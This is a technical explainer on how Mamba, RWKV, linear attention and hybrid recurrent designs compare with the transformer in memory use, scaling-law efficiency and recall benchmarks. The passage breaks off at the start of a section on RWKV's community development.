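# How Mamba, RWKV and linear attention fared against the transformer, and what that implies for interpretable architectures

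## Attention, recurrent memory and how two architectures are compared

A large language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text before it. Nearly all such models descend from the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, compares each token with all earlier ones and takes a weighted mix of them. Attention works well but takes a lot of computation on long texts. Since 2021, several designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory have come close to the transformer in quality. They include Mamba (the best-known state-space model), the recurrent design RWKV, and newer forms of linear attention.

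On their own, Mamba, RWKV and linear attention have not displaced the transformer in general-purpose language models. Hybrids that combine them with a minority of attention layers have spread since late 2025 among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is one example. The makers of the leading closed models do not disclose their designs. This record is some of the best evidence on what it takes to persuade laboratories to give up a design that works. Researchers who want architectures that are interpretable by design, meaning that people can read the internal computations directly instead of decoding them after training, would have to do the same.

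### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) divides each layer into two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network transforms each token's vector on its own. Only attention moves information from one position to another, so it is the part the rival designs replace.

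For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, explains the query as what a token is looking for, the key as what it makes available for matching, and the value as the information that gets mixed into the result. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output at position t is

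oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ),

where i and j run over all positions up to t. The dot product qₜ·kᵢ scores how well query and key match. The exponential and the division together make up the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A layer runs many such computations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each of them is a head.

The exponential in softmax matters a great deal for recall, the retrieval of an exact item from earlier in the text, such as a telephone number. Suppose one key scores 10 and a thousand others score 1. Softmax gives the high-scoring key 89% of the weight. If the weights were proportional to the scores, that key would get 1%.

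### What attention costs

A model responds to a prompt in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt, whose tokens are all known, so the hardware can handle them in parallel. The same is true in training. *Attention Is All You Need* presents this parallelism as a main advantage of attention, which connects all positions in a constant number of sequential steps, while the recurrent networks of the time needed a number that grew with the length of the text. In the second phase, decoding, the model generates its answer token by token. Each new token is part of the input for the next, so any architecture that generates this way must produce them in sequence.

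The amount of computation in prefill follows from a count in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). For n tokens with queries and keys of length d, an attention layer computes n² dot products of d multiplications each, applies the softmax to the n² scores, and uses another n²d multiplications to mix the values. The computation for making the queries, keys and values grows only linearly with n. A text twice as long therefore needs four times as many dot products. A language model skips the dot products with later tokens, which halves their number, but the number still grows quadratically.

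The quadratic growth in attention's computation hardly matters on short texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the computation per token in an attention layer at 4d² multiplications for its four matrices plus ds for the comparisons, where d is here the full width of the token vectors and s is the text length. Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, has a width of 4,096, so the comparisons require as many multiplications as the matrices only at 16,384 tokens. At 131,072 tokens they require eight times as many. The 2017 transformer translated sentences, which usually had fewer tokens than the vectors had dimensions, and at that length attention took less computation than recurrence.

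*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no algorithm can compute exact softmax attention in substantially less than quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis holds. This unproved hypothesis is roughly that certain logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. A substantially faster layer therefore probably has to compute something other than exact softmax attention.

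Decoding has a different bottleneck. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new one arrives, so serving software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Each new token then needs one query, which the layer compares with every stored key. The work per token grows in proportion to the length so far, and so does the memory. (Katharopoulos and colleagues have the work per generated token growing with the square of the length, which is true only of a model that recomputes everything at each step.)

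In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka calculates the cache size for each layer and text by multiplying the number of tokens, the number of heads, the numbers per head, two (for a key and a value) and the bytes per number. A full-attention layer in the Olmo 3 7B configuration has 32 heads, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, so one token takes 32 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 KiB. At 32,000 tokens, the layer's cache takes 500 MiB. (Merrill and colleagues give 512 MiB because their "32K" means 32,768 tokens.) A stack of 32 such layers would need 15.6 GiB for a single text, more than the 12.7 GiB that the model's 6.8 billion parameters occupy at the same precision.

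The recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid instead keeps 30 tables of 96 by 192 numbers. These 552,960 numbers take up 1.05 MiB, however long the text gets.

| One layer at 32,000 tokens | Memory | Multiple of the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 key-value heads | 500 MiB | 474 |
| Full attention, 8 shared key-value heads | 125 MiB | 119 |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens, 8 shared key-value heads | 16 MiB | 15 |
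| Recurrent state (Gated DeltaNet) | 1.05 MiB | 1 |

The two middle rows show ways to make attention more efficient. Several heads can share one set of keys and values, and sliding-window attention reads only a fixed number of recent tokens. Sparse attention, a third method, reads a selected subset of earlier tokens, wherever they are in the sequence. All three still store individual tokens and look them up. The last row shows a different kind of memory that takes up only 1.05 MiB, as much as the first row's layer uses for 67 tokens.

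### From attention to a recurrent state

Linear attention gets to a fixed-size memory by dropping the softmax. Katharopoulos and colleagues replace exp(q·k) with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function that keeps every entry positive. The upper half of the attention formula then becomes a sum in which the query is a common factor:

Σᵢ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ)·φ(qₜ)) = (Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(qₜ).

The bracket on the right no longer contains the query. It is a table of numbers whose size does not depend on the length of the text, and each new token adds one term to it. The denominator simplifies in the same way. The trick does not work for softmax, because the φ that reproduces the exponential would need infinitely many dimensions. Linear attention is therefore a different operation from softmax attention and is not guaranteed to do the same job.

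Without φ and the lower half, which many later designs leave out or handle in other ways, two lines remain:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜqₜ.

S is the recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that summarises the sequence so far and that the layer updates at each token. The product vₜkₜᵀ links the value to its key, and multiplying S by a query gives a mix of all stored values, each weighted by how closely its key matches the query.

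But the entries overlap, so reading one can also return part of another. Suppose the values are single numbers and the keys are vectors of length one. Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8) gives the state (6, 4). Reading with the first key then returns 6 instead of 3, and reading with the second returns 6.8 instead of 5. Only keys at right angles to each other stay separate, and a state with 96 key dimensions can hold at most 96 of them. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that nothing is ever removed from such a state. Old entries only shrink relative to a growing total, and the values eventually become hard to tell apart.

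One remedy is decay, in which the layer multiplies the old state by a factor αₜ between 0 and 1 before adding a new entry: Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ. With α fixed at 0.99, an entry keeps 37% of its weight after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000. At a fixed rate, a filler word and a name fade equally fast, so newer designs compute α from the current token. This is called input-dependent gating, and Mamba's selection mechanism is an early form of it. The network can then learn to preserve its memory through one passage and clear it at the start of the next. Decay is still "a blunt tool", as Peng and colleagues put it, because it fades every entry together and cannot remove only the value stored under one key.

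The delta rule can. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) describes it as erasing the old value under the current key and writing a new one. The layer reads what the state now returns for kₜ, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference, scaled by a strength βₜ:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ.

In the example, with β = 1, the state returns 1.8 for the second key before the second write, so the layer adds 3.2 instead of 5. Reading with the second key then gives exactly 5. Reading with the first gives 4.92, which is better than 6 but still wrong. The correction makes the newest entry exact, but older entries still contain errors because the state has too little room. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Olmo Hybrid, combines this correction with an input-dependent decay.

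All of these designs are cases of one update:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Mₜ + vₜkₜᵀ.

The matrix Mₜ determines what happens to the old memory, and the second term is the new entry. *SANE* (2026) writes RWKV-7 in this shape, and Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, use nearly the same equation to define state-space models in general. (Some papers print the transposed state, which reverses the order of the factors.)

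| Design | Mₜ, the treatment of the old state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | I: keep everything |
| RWKV-5 | diag(w): one decay rate per key dimension, fixed after training |
| RWKV-6 | diag(wₜ): the same, computed from the token |
| Mamba | a separate diagonal for each row of the state, computed from the token |
| Mamba-2 | αₜI: one rate for the whole head, computed from the token |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ): decay plus correction under the current key |
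| RWKV-7 | diag(wₜ) − κₜ(aₜ⊙κₜ)ᵀ: decay per dimension, and a correction under a removal key κₜ of its own |

Mamba and Gated DeltaNet also scale the new entry, Gated DeltaNet by βₜ. In RWKV-7, aₜ sets a separate correction strength for each dimension (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) refines these controls further by letting the layer set how much it erases separately from how much it writes. The table also shows that the family names now overlap. A state-space model is a layer that carries a recurrent state through a linear update and allows parallel training, and by that definition linear attention is the simplest state-space model.

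Unlike the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced, these layers can be trained in parallel. The older networks passed their state through a nonlinear function at every token, so training had to go step by step. With a linear update, software can cut the text into chunks, compute everything inside a chunk as large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do fast, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. But each new Mₜ needs its own version of that software. According to *Gated Delta Networks*, the delta rule got little attention, despite good results, until an efficient chunked algorithm for it appeared in 2024. Switching from the transformer also requires work on serving software and training recipes, and it carries the risk of failed runs.

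In a pure recurrent model, every layer mixes tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention. A hybrid has both kinds of layer, usually with more recurrent layers than attention layers. With three recurrent layers for each attention layer, the 32-layer stack above would need about 4,025 MiB at 32,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 MiB if every layer used attention. The eight attention layers use nearly all of that 4,025 MiB, so the hybrid's memory still grows with the length of the text, but at a quarter of the rate.

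### Judging whether two architectures are equal

The most common yardstick is loss at matched training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen: it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers train both architectures at several sizes on the same data and fit a curve to the results, usually

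L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A and B scale the loss added by a limited model and limited data, and the exponents α and β (unrelated to the gates above) set how fast the added loss shrinks as N and D grow. Training takes roughly 6ND operations.

Two such curves give the savings factor, which is the training compute an ordinary transformer needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the competing architecture needs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls the same ratio the compute multiplier. A factor of 1.25 means the transformer needs 25% more compute.

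Some invented but realistic numbers show how it behaves. Let a transformer have E = 1.6, A = 70, B = 95 and both exponents 0.22. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, its loss is 2.41. A challenger is identical except that B is 84, about 12% lower. On the same tokens it reaches 2.37, a difference that looks like nothing. But it gets to 2.41 with only 80 billion tokens, and if a token costs the same to process in both designs, the savings factor is 1.75. Small exponents inflate small advantages. (Merrill and colleagues write that dividing B by k also divides the required data by k; by their own formula the divisor is k^(1/β), a far larger number.)

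A small change in E can greatly raise or lower the factor. If the challenger's E were 1.63 instead of 1.60, the factor at the same loss would drop from 1.75 to 1.14, and fitted coefficients are seldom known that precisely. For a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, Merrill and colleagues project that 20.9 billion tokens would be as effective as 35.1 billion for the architecture it is compared with. That is a factor of 1.68, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 3.47.

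The factor also depends on the loss at which one measures it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, and found the transformer 7.9 times as efficient at one loss level and 29 times at a lower one. A savings factor reported without its loss level, or measured only on small models, is weak evidence about a large model. Tuning also affects the comparison, because badly chosen settings worsen an architecture's curve and an untuned baseline makes every challenger look better than it is.

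Near parity means quality close to a transformer's at matched training compute, whether slightly worse or slightly better. As the invented example shows, an architecture can be near parity and still have a savings factor well above or below 1.

Loss is an average over all tokens, but users care about particular tasks, so papers add downstream tests such as exam questions, mathematics and programming. Comparisons between models from different developers are easy to misread. Raschka gives the example of Ling 2.5, a hybrid whose developers report 3.5 times the throughput of the transformer Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens. The two models have similar total size but differ in active parameters and much else, so the speedup cannot be attributed to the recurrent layers.

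Long-text tests check whether a model retains the information that a fixed-size memory is most likely to lose. A typical test hides one or more facts in thousands of tokens of filler, and the model has to retrieve them at the end. Serving efficiency, which a loss curve doesn't show, is measured by memory per text, the number of texts one machine can handle at once, and tokens generated per second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, at Amazon's cloud division, replaced half the attention layers of the transformer Qwen3-32B with recurrent ones. They report room for about twice as many simultaneous texts and up to 2.3 times the generation speed at a length of 128,000 tokens.

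A loss curve can also hide weaknesses. Suppose 2% of the tokens in ordinary text require exact recall, and an alternative architecture's loss on those tokens is one point higher than the transformer's. This raises its average loss by 0.02, which an improvement of about 0.02 on all the other tokens would cancel. The two loss curves would then coincide, even though the alternative could not reliably copy a number from an earlier page.

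Merrill and colleagues found something similar. At a billion parameters, their pure Gated DeltaNet model did slightly better than the transformer on a broad set of text prediction tasks, with 0.677 bits per byte against 0.682 (lower is better). They also trained small models of each type solely on a recall task, in which the model reads a list of 128 zeros and ones and then gives the digit at a stated position. The transformer was right 96% of the time and the pure recurrent model 68%, where guessing would get 50%.

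## Mamba: matching small transformers and falling short on recall

Mamba's lineage starts with S4, a state-space layer that Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021). S4 treats each coordinate of the token vectors as a separate signal, or channel, and gives every channel a state h of N numbers. In continuous time the state follows h′(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t). Text arrives in discrete tokens, so a step size Δ converts this equation into an update per token:

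hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ, yₜ = Chₜ.

Ā determines how much of the old state is kept. In linear attention terms, B̄ is the key, x the value and C the query.

In S4 all of these are constants after training, so an input from i tokens ago always enters the output with the same weight, CĀⁱB̄. This weighted sum is a convolution, which hardware can compute for all positions at once, so S4 trains as a convolution and generates as a recurrence. But the weights depend only on how long ago a token came, not on what it was, which suits audio better than text.

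H3, the design of *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), put a short convolution in front of such a layer and multiplied the layer's input and output by other functions of the tokens. The layer itself still mixed tokens by distance alone. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) showed the effect of this limitation with selective copying, a task in which the model must reproduce only the few meaningful tokens that lie at random distances among filler. S4 got 18.3% right, and S4 inside the H3 design got 57.0%.

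### What selection adds

Mamba uses small linear maps to compute Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from each token's vector, and keeps only A fixed across tokens. Gu and Dao call this selection. The layer multiplies the old state by exp(ΔₜA). Because A is negative, a large Δₜ erases most of the state and a small one preserves it. The layer then adds ΔₜBₜxₜ and multiplies the result by Cₜ to produce its output.

In the simplest case, with one number per state, the update becomes

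hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ,

where the gate gₜ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from the current token. Suppose the state is 5 and the input is 2. A gate of 0.01 gives 4.97, so the layer has ignored the token. A gate of 0.99 gives 2.03, so the token has replaced nearly everything before it. The same gate controls writing and forgetting, which matters later.

Replacing S4 with the selective layer, with nothing else changed, raised the selective copying score from 18.3% to 97.0%, and the full Mamba design reached 99.8%. Gu and Dao also trained two-layer models to complete a pair they had seen before (after "Harry Potter", the next "Harry" should be followed by "Potter"). Mamba learned this on sequences of 256 tokens and still did it perfectly at 1,048,576. But the task used a vocabulary of only 16 tokens and required the model to remember just one of them, so the result doesn't show that Mamba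 solved the recall problem.

### How the scan uses GPU memory

Selection makes the layer's weights vary from token to token, so the layer is no longer a convolution, and training needs another way to avoid processing the text one step at a time.

Gu and Dao used a parallel scan. Each token's update has the form h → ah + b. Two updates in a row give a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form, so a processor can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Merging the updates for 2,048 tokens takes 11 rounds, and recovering the intermediate states takes about 11 more.

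The other obstacle is memory traffic. The states take N times as much memory as the layer's inputs, and N was typically 16. A GPU has a large, slow main memory and a small, fast one on the chip, and the speed of moving data limits most operations other than matrix multiplication. Mamba's software therefore loads Δ, A, B and C into the fast memory, builds and scans the states there, and writes back only the outputs. Training needs the intermediate states again to compute gradients, and the software recomputes them instead of storing them. With these changes, the layer took no more memory than an optimised transformer, and Gu and Dao measured five times the generation throughput of transformers of similar size.

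### What "twice its size" rested on

The 2023 paper claimed that Mamba's 3-billion-parameter model beat transformers of its own size and matched ones twice as large. The Mamba models had between 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The largest averaged 63.3% on six multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks. Pythia, a family of open transformers trained with the same data, tokenizer and token count, averaged 59.1% at 2.8 billion parameters and 61.7% at 6.9 billion.

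The claim that Mamba matches transformers twice its size was true of Pythia. Against a more modern transformer recipe, which Gu and Dao call Transformer++, the only evidence was loss curves for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, where Mamba matched transformers of its own size rather than twice its size.

In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter Transformer++ alongside Mamba's successor. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

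| Model, 300 billion tokens of the Pile | Perplexity | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.73 | 55.7% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 6.22 | 59.9% |
| Transformer++, 2.7B | 6.13 | 60.2% |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 6.09 | 60.2% |
| Mamba-2 with 6 attention layers of 64 | 5.95 | 61.0% |

The two transformers are 4.5 points apart on the same data, which is at least as much as either Mamba gained over Pythia. The advantage in the original headline came from the training recipe. Once that is accounted for, Transformer++ and Mamba-2 are nearly equal, with a difference in loss of about 0.007. Matching a transformer this closely was still an achievement for a model with no attention, since earlier designs had not managed it, but it gave laboratories no reason based on quality to switch.

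### Recasting the layer as matrix multiplication

Mamba's scan also does not use the matrix-multiplication units, which are the fastest part of a modern GPU. Mamba-2 is a version of the layer that uses them.

Mamba-2 replaces Mamba's many separate decays with one decay αₜ for a whole head of 64 or 128 channels. The contribution of token i to the output at token t is then

(αₜαₜ₋₁⋯αᵢ₊₁)(Cₜ·Bᵢ)xᵢ.

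A single matrix multiplication computes the dot products Cₜ·Bᵢ for all pairs of tokens in a chunk, like the comparisons in attention. A table of decay products then scales them entry by entry. If each state entry had its own decay, the decay could not be factored out of the dot product and this shortcut would fail. Dao and Gu concede that the shared decay makes the layer slightly less expressive.

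In return, the Mamba-2 layer ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and could hold a state eight times as large with little slowdown. It became faster than an optimised attention implementation at 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. A whole Mamba-2 model could still train more slowly than a transformer on short texts, because half of a transformer's layers are feed-forward networks, which run very efficiently on hardware.

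Mamba-2 also removed a problem that appears only in large training runs. When several GPUs share one layer, they have to stop and add up their partial results. Mamba needed two such stops per block, while Mamba-2 and transformers need one. Dao and Gu estimate that communication takes perhaps 10–20% of the time in large transformer runs, so doubling it would have slowed training noticeably. Dao and Gu also describe the software and methods built around transformers as a major obstacle to adopting anything else, and much of their paper is an attempt to make switching easier.

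### The test at 8 billion parameters

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, ran the comparison that the earlier work lacked. Most of them worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, and Dao and Gu were co-authors, so the study was not independent of Mamba's creators. The team trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same settings. They then trained the transformer and Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens, leaving out Mamba because it trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2.

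The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on five standard tests of common sense and school science. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer averaged 67.9% and Mamba-2 averaged 68.6%. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the averages were 68.1% and 70.6%.

The pure models fell well behind on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer trained on 1.1 trillion tokens scored 46.3%, Mamba-2 29.2% and Mamba 28.0%, where guessing would get 25%. The gap came from the question format, not a lack of knowledge. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the lettered options and measured the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer, the transformer got 39.2%, Mamba 39.3% and Mamba-2 38.2%. The usual format requires the model to work out which answer is right and then match it to a letter, A to D, that it read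 earlier, which the pure models were much slower to learn.

With 3.5 trillion tokens the gap shrank to 1.4 points. But the five examples still helped the transformer more: they added 4.4 points to its score and 1.5 to that of pure Mamba-2. (The paper's text gives the second figure as the hybrid's, but its table has it under the pure model.)

More training did not fix Mamba-2's trouble with copying. In the phonebook test, a model reads a list of names and phone numbers and then must give one person's number. The transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, the length it was trained on. Mamba and Mamba-2 started making mistakes at about 500 tokens. After the longer training, Mamba-2 started making them at about 1,000. The wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory".

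They also built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. The table gives accuracies for the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. In the needle tests, the model has to find a fact in up to 4,000 tokens of other text.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve standard tasks, average | 53.2% | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| MMLU with five examples | 50.1% | 48.7% | 53.6% |
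| Hardest single-needle test | 75.3% | 83.0% | 95.8% |
| Needle among many similar ones | 94.0% | 13.8% | 95.5% |
| Nine tasks on long natural documents | 40.7% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

In the two needle rows, pure Mamba-2 reliably retained one odd fact among thousands of tokens, and did so better than the transformer. It failed when the text was full of facts of the same kind and any of them might be needed.

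Four attention layers were enough to fix this. The hybrid did the phonebook test perfectly up to 5,500 tokens, beyond its training length, and a version trained further on longer texts did so past 150,000. Dao and Gu had seen the same pattern in small models. Replacing one of 48 layers with attention lowered perplexity from 8.60 to 8.38, and using six attention layers lowered it to 8.26, compared with 8.68 for the transformer.

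When Waleffe and colleagues extended both models to 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the transformer beat the hybrid by about a point on the natural documents. Its lead was largest on questions whose answers were spread over several documents mixed in with irrelevant ones (48.2% against 41.9% on one such test at 32,000 tokens). The hybrid was also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

Their prediction that the hybrid would generate up to eight times as fast should be partly discounted, because its attention layers share keys and values among heads and the transformer's do not. The transformer's KV cache takes up 512 KiB per token and the hybrid's 16 KiB, by the calculation used earlier. Having fewer attention layers reduces the cache by a factor of 8, and the sharing, which a transformer could also adopt, reduces it by a further factor of 4.

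### Why a fixed state loses things

A model with a fixed-size state must lose some information once its input is long enough. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. If the model has to repeat back a random string of n symbols from an alphabet of V, there are Vⁿ possible strings. Once Vⁿ exceeds 2ᵇ, some strings must lead to the same state, and the model will give the same answer for each of them. For example, an 8-bit state has 256 values, so the model can reproduce at most 256 of the 1,000 three-digit strings. A transformer avoids this limit because its KV cache grows with the text.

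Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are long enough. In their experiments, transformers learned to copy more efficiently and handled new lengths better. Pretrained transformers were also far better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving text from the prompt.

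Zhou (2026) generalised the argument in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proving that no model can combine constant computation per token, a state of constant size and the ability to recall a number of facts that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Zhou sorted 52 published architectures by these properties and found none with all three. The proof assumes nothing about how the state works, so it holds for any update rule.

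These theorems are about arbitrary text. Ordinary prose is predictable, so a model can lose most of its exact wording and still predict the next word well.

The theorems also leave a lot unexplained, because real models fail long before their state runs out of bits. The 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has 56 layers, each with about a million state numbers. At two bytes per number, the whole state takes up 112 MiB. The KV cache of the transformer in the same test reaches that size after 224 tokens. A ten-digit phone number carries 33 bits, so the state has enough bits for about 28 million of them, yet the model made mistakes on lists of about 1,000 tokens.

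Overlap between keys is probably part of the reason. Keys in this model have 128 dimensions, so a head can keep at most 128 entries fully separate, but reading a phonebook of 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 writes unless the gates suppress some of them. One would therefore expect the memory to be fuzzy. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora and colleagues designed a test for this kind of recall, in which the model reads many key-value pairs and then has to give the values for several of the keys. When Dao and Gu ran a hard version of it, Mamba did badly and Mamba-2 did well. Enlarging the state dimension from 16 to 64 and then to 256 improved the results each time. In that test, with small models, Mamba-2 even beat ordinary attention.

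### When the question comes first

If limited memory were the only problem, the models should succeed when they know in advance which name to look up, because they would need to remember only one line of the phonebook. Waleffe and colleagues tested this by putting the name before the list. The pure models improved, but they still failed before the input reached 4,096 tokens.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, worked out why. They tested NVIDIA's Mamba-2 and Mistral AI's Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter coding model. In one version of the test, they put the word "target" before the correct entry. On long phonebooks, this more than doubled the accuracy of NVIDIA's model without shortening the list or enlarging the state.

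They then ran the unmarked prompt with gate values copied from the marked one, for only the ten tokens of the right number, and accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. The reverse swap lowered accuracy. Turning up the gates on those ten tokens made the model nearly perfect. The state can therefore hold the number and the model can read it out, so the failure lies in the gating that controls whether the number is written to the state.

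The cause is that selection computes each layer's gate from the current token's vector alone, so the gate can respond to the question only after earlier layers have mixed the question into that vector. With the extra word, Yarden and colleagues could tell from a token's vector whether the token belonged to the right entry after one or two layers. Without it, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates lagged several layers further behind. The layers that matter most for storing the number are in the early and middle parts of the network, so many of them process the token before its relevance affects their gates.

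This is more encouraging for recurrent models than the impossibility proofs, because different training or a different way of computing gates might fix the problem. But a fix would only help when the question comes before the text. Users often paste a document first and ask about it afterwards, or ask a second question about the same document. The model has then processed the text without the question and may have discarded information it needs for the answer.

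### Where recurrent and hybrid models do better

Attention has weaknesses of its own. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied models that have to infer a noisy linear rule from a stream of examples. A good predictor updates a running estimate with each example. Among simple one-layer models, the state-space model does this as well as any scheme whose weights depend only on how old an example is, and linear attention does somewhat worse. State-space models also need less memory when the relevant input is at a known distance. But when the model has to find an earlier item by its content, a state-space model needs exponentially more width than softmax attention to reach the same error rate. Experiments with Llama-style transformers and Mamba-2 agreed with the theory.

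Transformers also struggle with texts longer than those they were trained on. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 150 million parameters to find a short sequence in a text and repeat what followed it. After training on at most 100 tokens, Mamba-2 held up better on longer texts than a transformer with standard position encoding, and hybrids were close to perfect until the texts were about ten times as long. Hybrids also needed the least data to learn the task, about a tenth of what the pure state-space models needed. But the transformer did better than both the hybrids and the pure state-space models when the answer was the position of a token instead of the text after it.

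Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, suggest why a hybrid can beat both pure attention and pure recurrent models. One of their tasks is to find the most recent number in a long text and then copy the token that many places back. A recurrent state can easily keep track of the latest number, which attention may need a very long window to find. Attention can then easily copy the right token, whereas a recurrent state would have to store every token that might be asked for. They proved that pure models of either kind need a lot of parameters or working memory for such tasks, and built small hybrids that do not. Hybrids that learned the tasks from data beat pure models with up to six times as many parameters. The tasks are all synthetic, and nobody has shown how often ordinary text requires such a combination.

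### Mamba-3 and the fate of the pure models

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), again including Gu and Dao, made three changes to the layer in *Mamba-3*. Each write now blends the current token with the one before it. The state can now rotate as well as decay, which helps with state tracking, such as following whether a running count is odd or even. The third change uses hardware that sits idle during generation, when Mamba does about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves, while an NVIDIA H100 chip can do about 295 in a matrix multiplication. A variant of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much computation on the same state in about the same generation time.

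With 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, this variant averaged 57.6% on standard tasks, against 55.4% for the transformer and 55.7% for Mamba-2. A Llama model of about the same size took seven times as long as basic Mamba-3 to generate 16,384 tokens, but almost the same time to generate 512.

Mamba-3 still trailed the transformer on two recall tests, which require pulling facts out of web pages and other documents, even at only 2,000 tokens. The transformer scored 48.9% and 58.4%, while the stronger Mamba-3 variant scored 36.3% and 29.3%. Gated DeltaNet, which corrects overlapping entries, scored 32.7% and 28.3%, so the correction alone does not close the gap. Mamba-3 did better on simple needle tests at 4,096 tokens, twice the training length. The transformer scored zero, possibly because of its position encoding, and basic Mamba-3 scored 88.2% on the easiest test. A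 hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers for each attention layer beat the transformer on both document tests, with 58.5% and 65.9%. Lahoti and colleagues predict that layers like theirs will be "predominantly used in hybrid architectures".

Most companies that had released pure Mamba models later favored hybrids or transformers. Mistral AI published Codestral Mamba in July 2024, but its main open-weight language models of 2025, such as Mistral Small 3, were transformers. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba in August 2024 and followed it in 2025 with Falcon-H1, which runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer. NVIDIA had released the weights of both its pure Mamba-2 model and its hybrid, and it developed the hybrid further into the Nemotron models.

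## RWKV, and the uses where other architectures took hold

The companies that released pure Mamba models could afford to try other designs, and most of them did. RWKV is a pure recurrent family that grew up without a large laboratory behind it. Its founder is Peng Bo, a physics graduate and former hedge-fund trader who publishes as BlinkDL. According to Shenzhen Daily's *Startup's LLM redefining AI landscape* (2024), he came to the problem through AI-generated novels, which need long texts. OpenAI asked whether he would like to work there, and he declined because he wanted to build open models. (The newspaper dates RWKV's release to early 2020, but RWKV's version history puts the first commit on 9 August 2021.)

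RWKV-2 was the first version that ran as a recurrent network. Peng invented an add-on for it that compared tokens in pairs so the model could copy directly from earlier text. He never included the add-on in the main models because he wanted to see how far a purely recurrent design could go.

### A community project on sponsored compute

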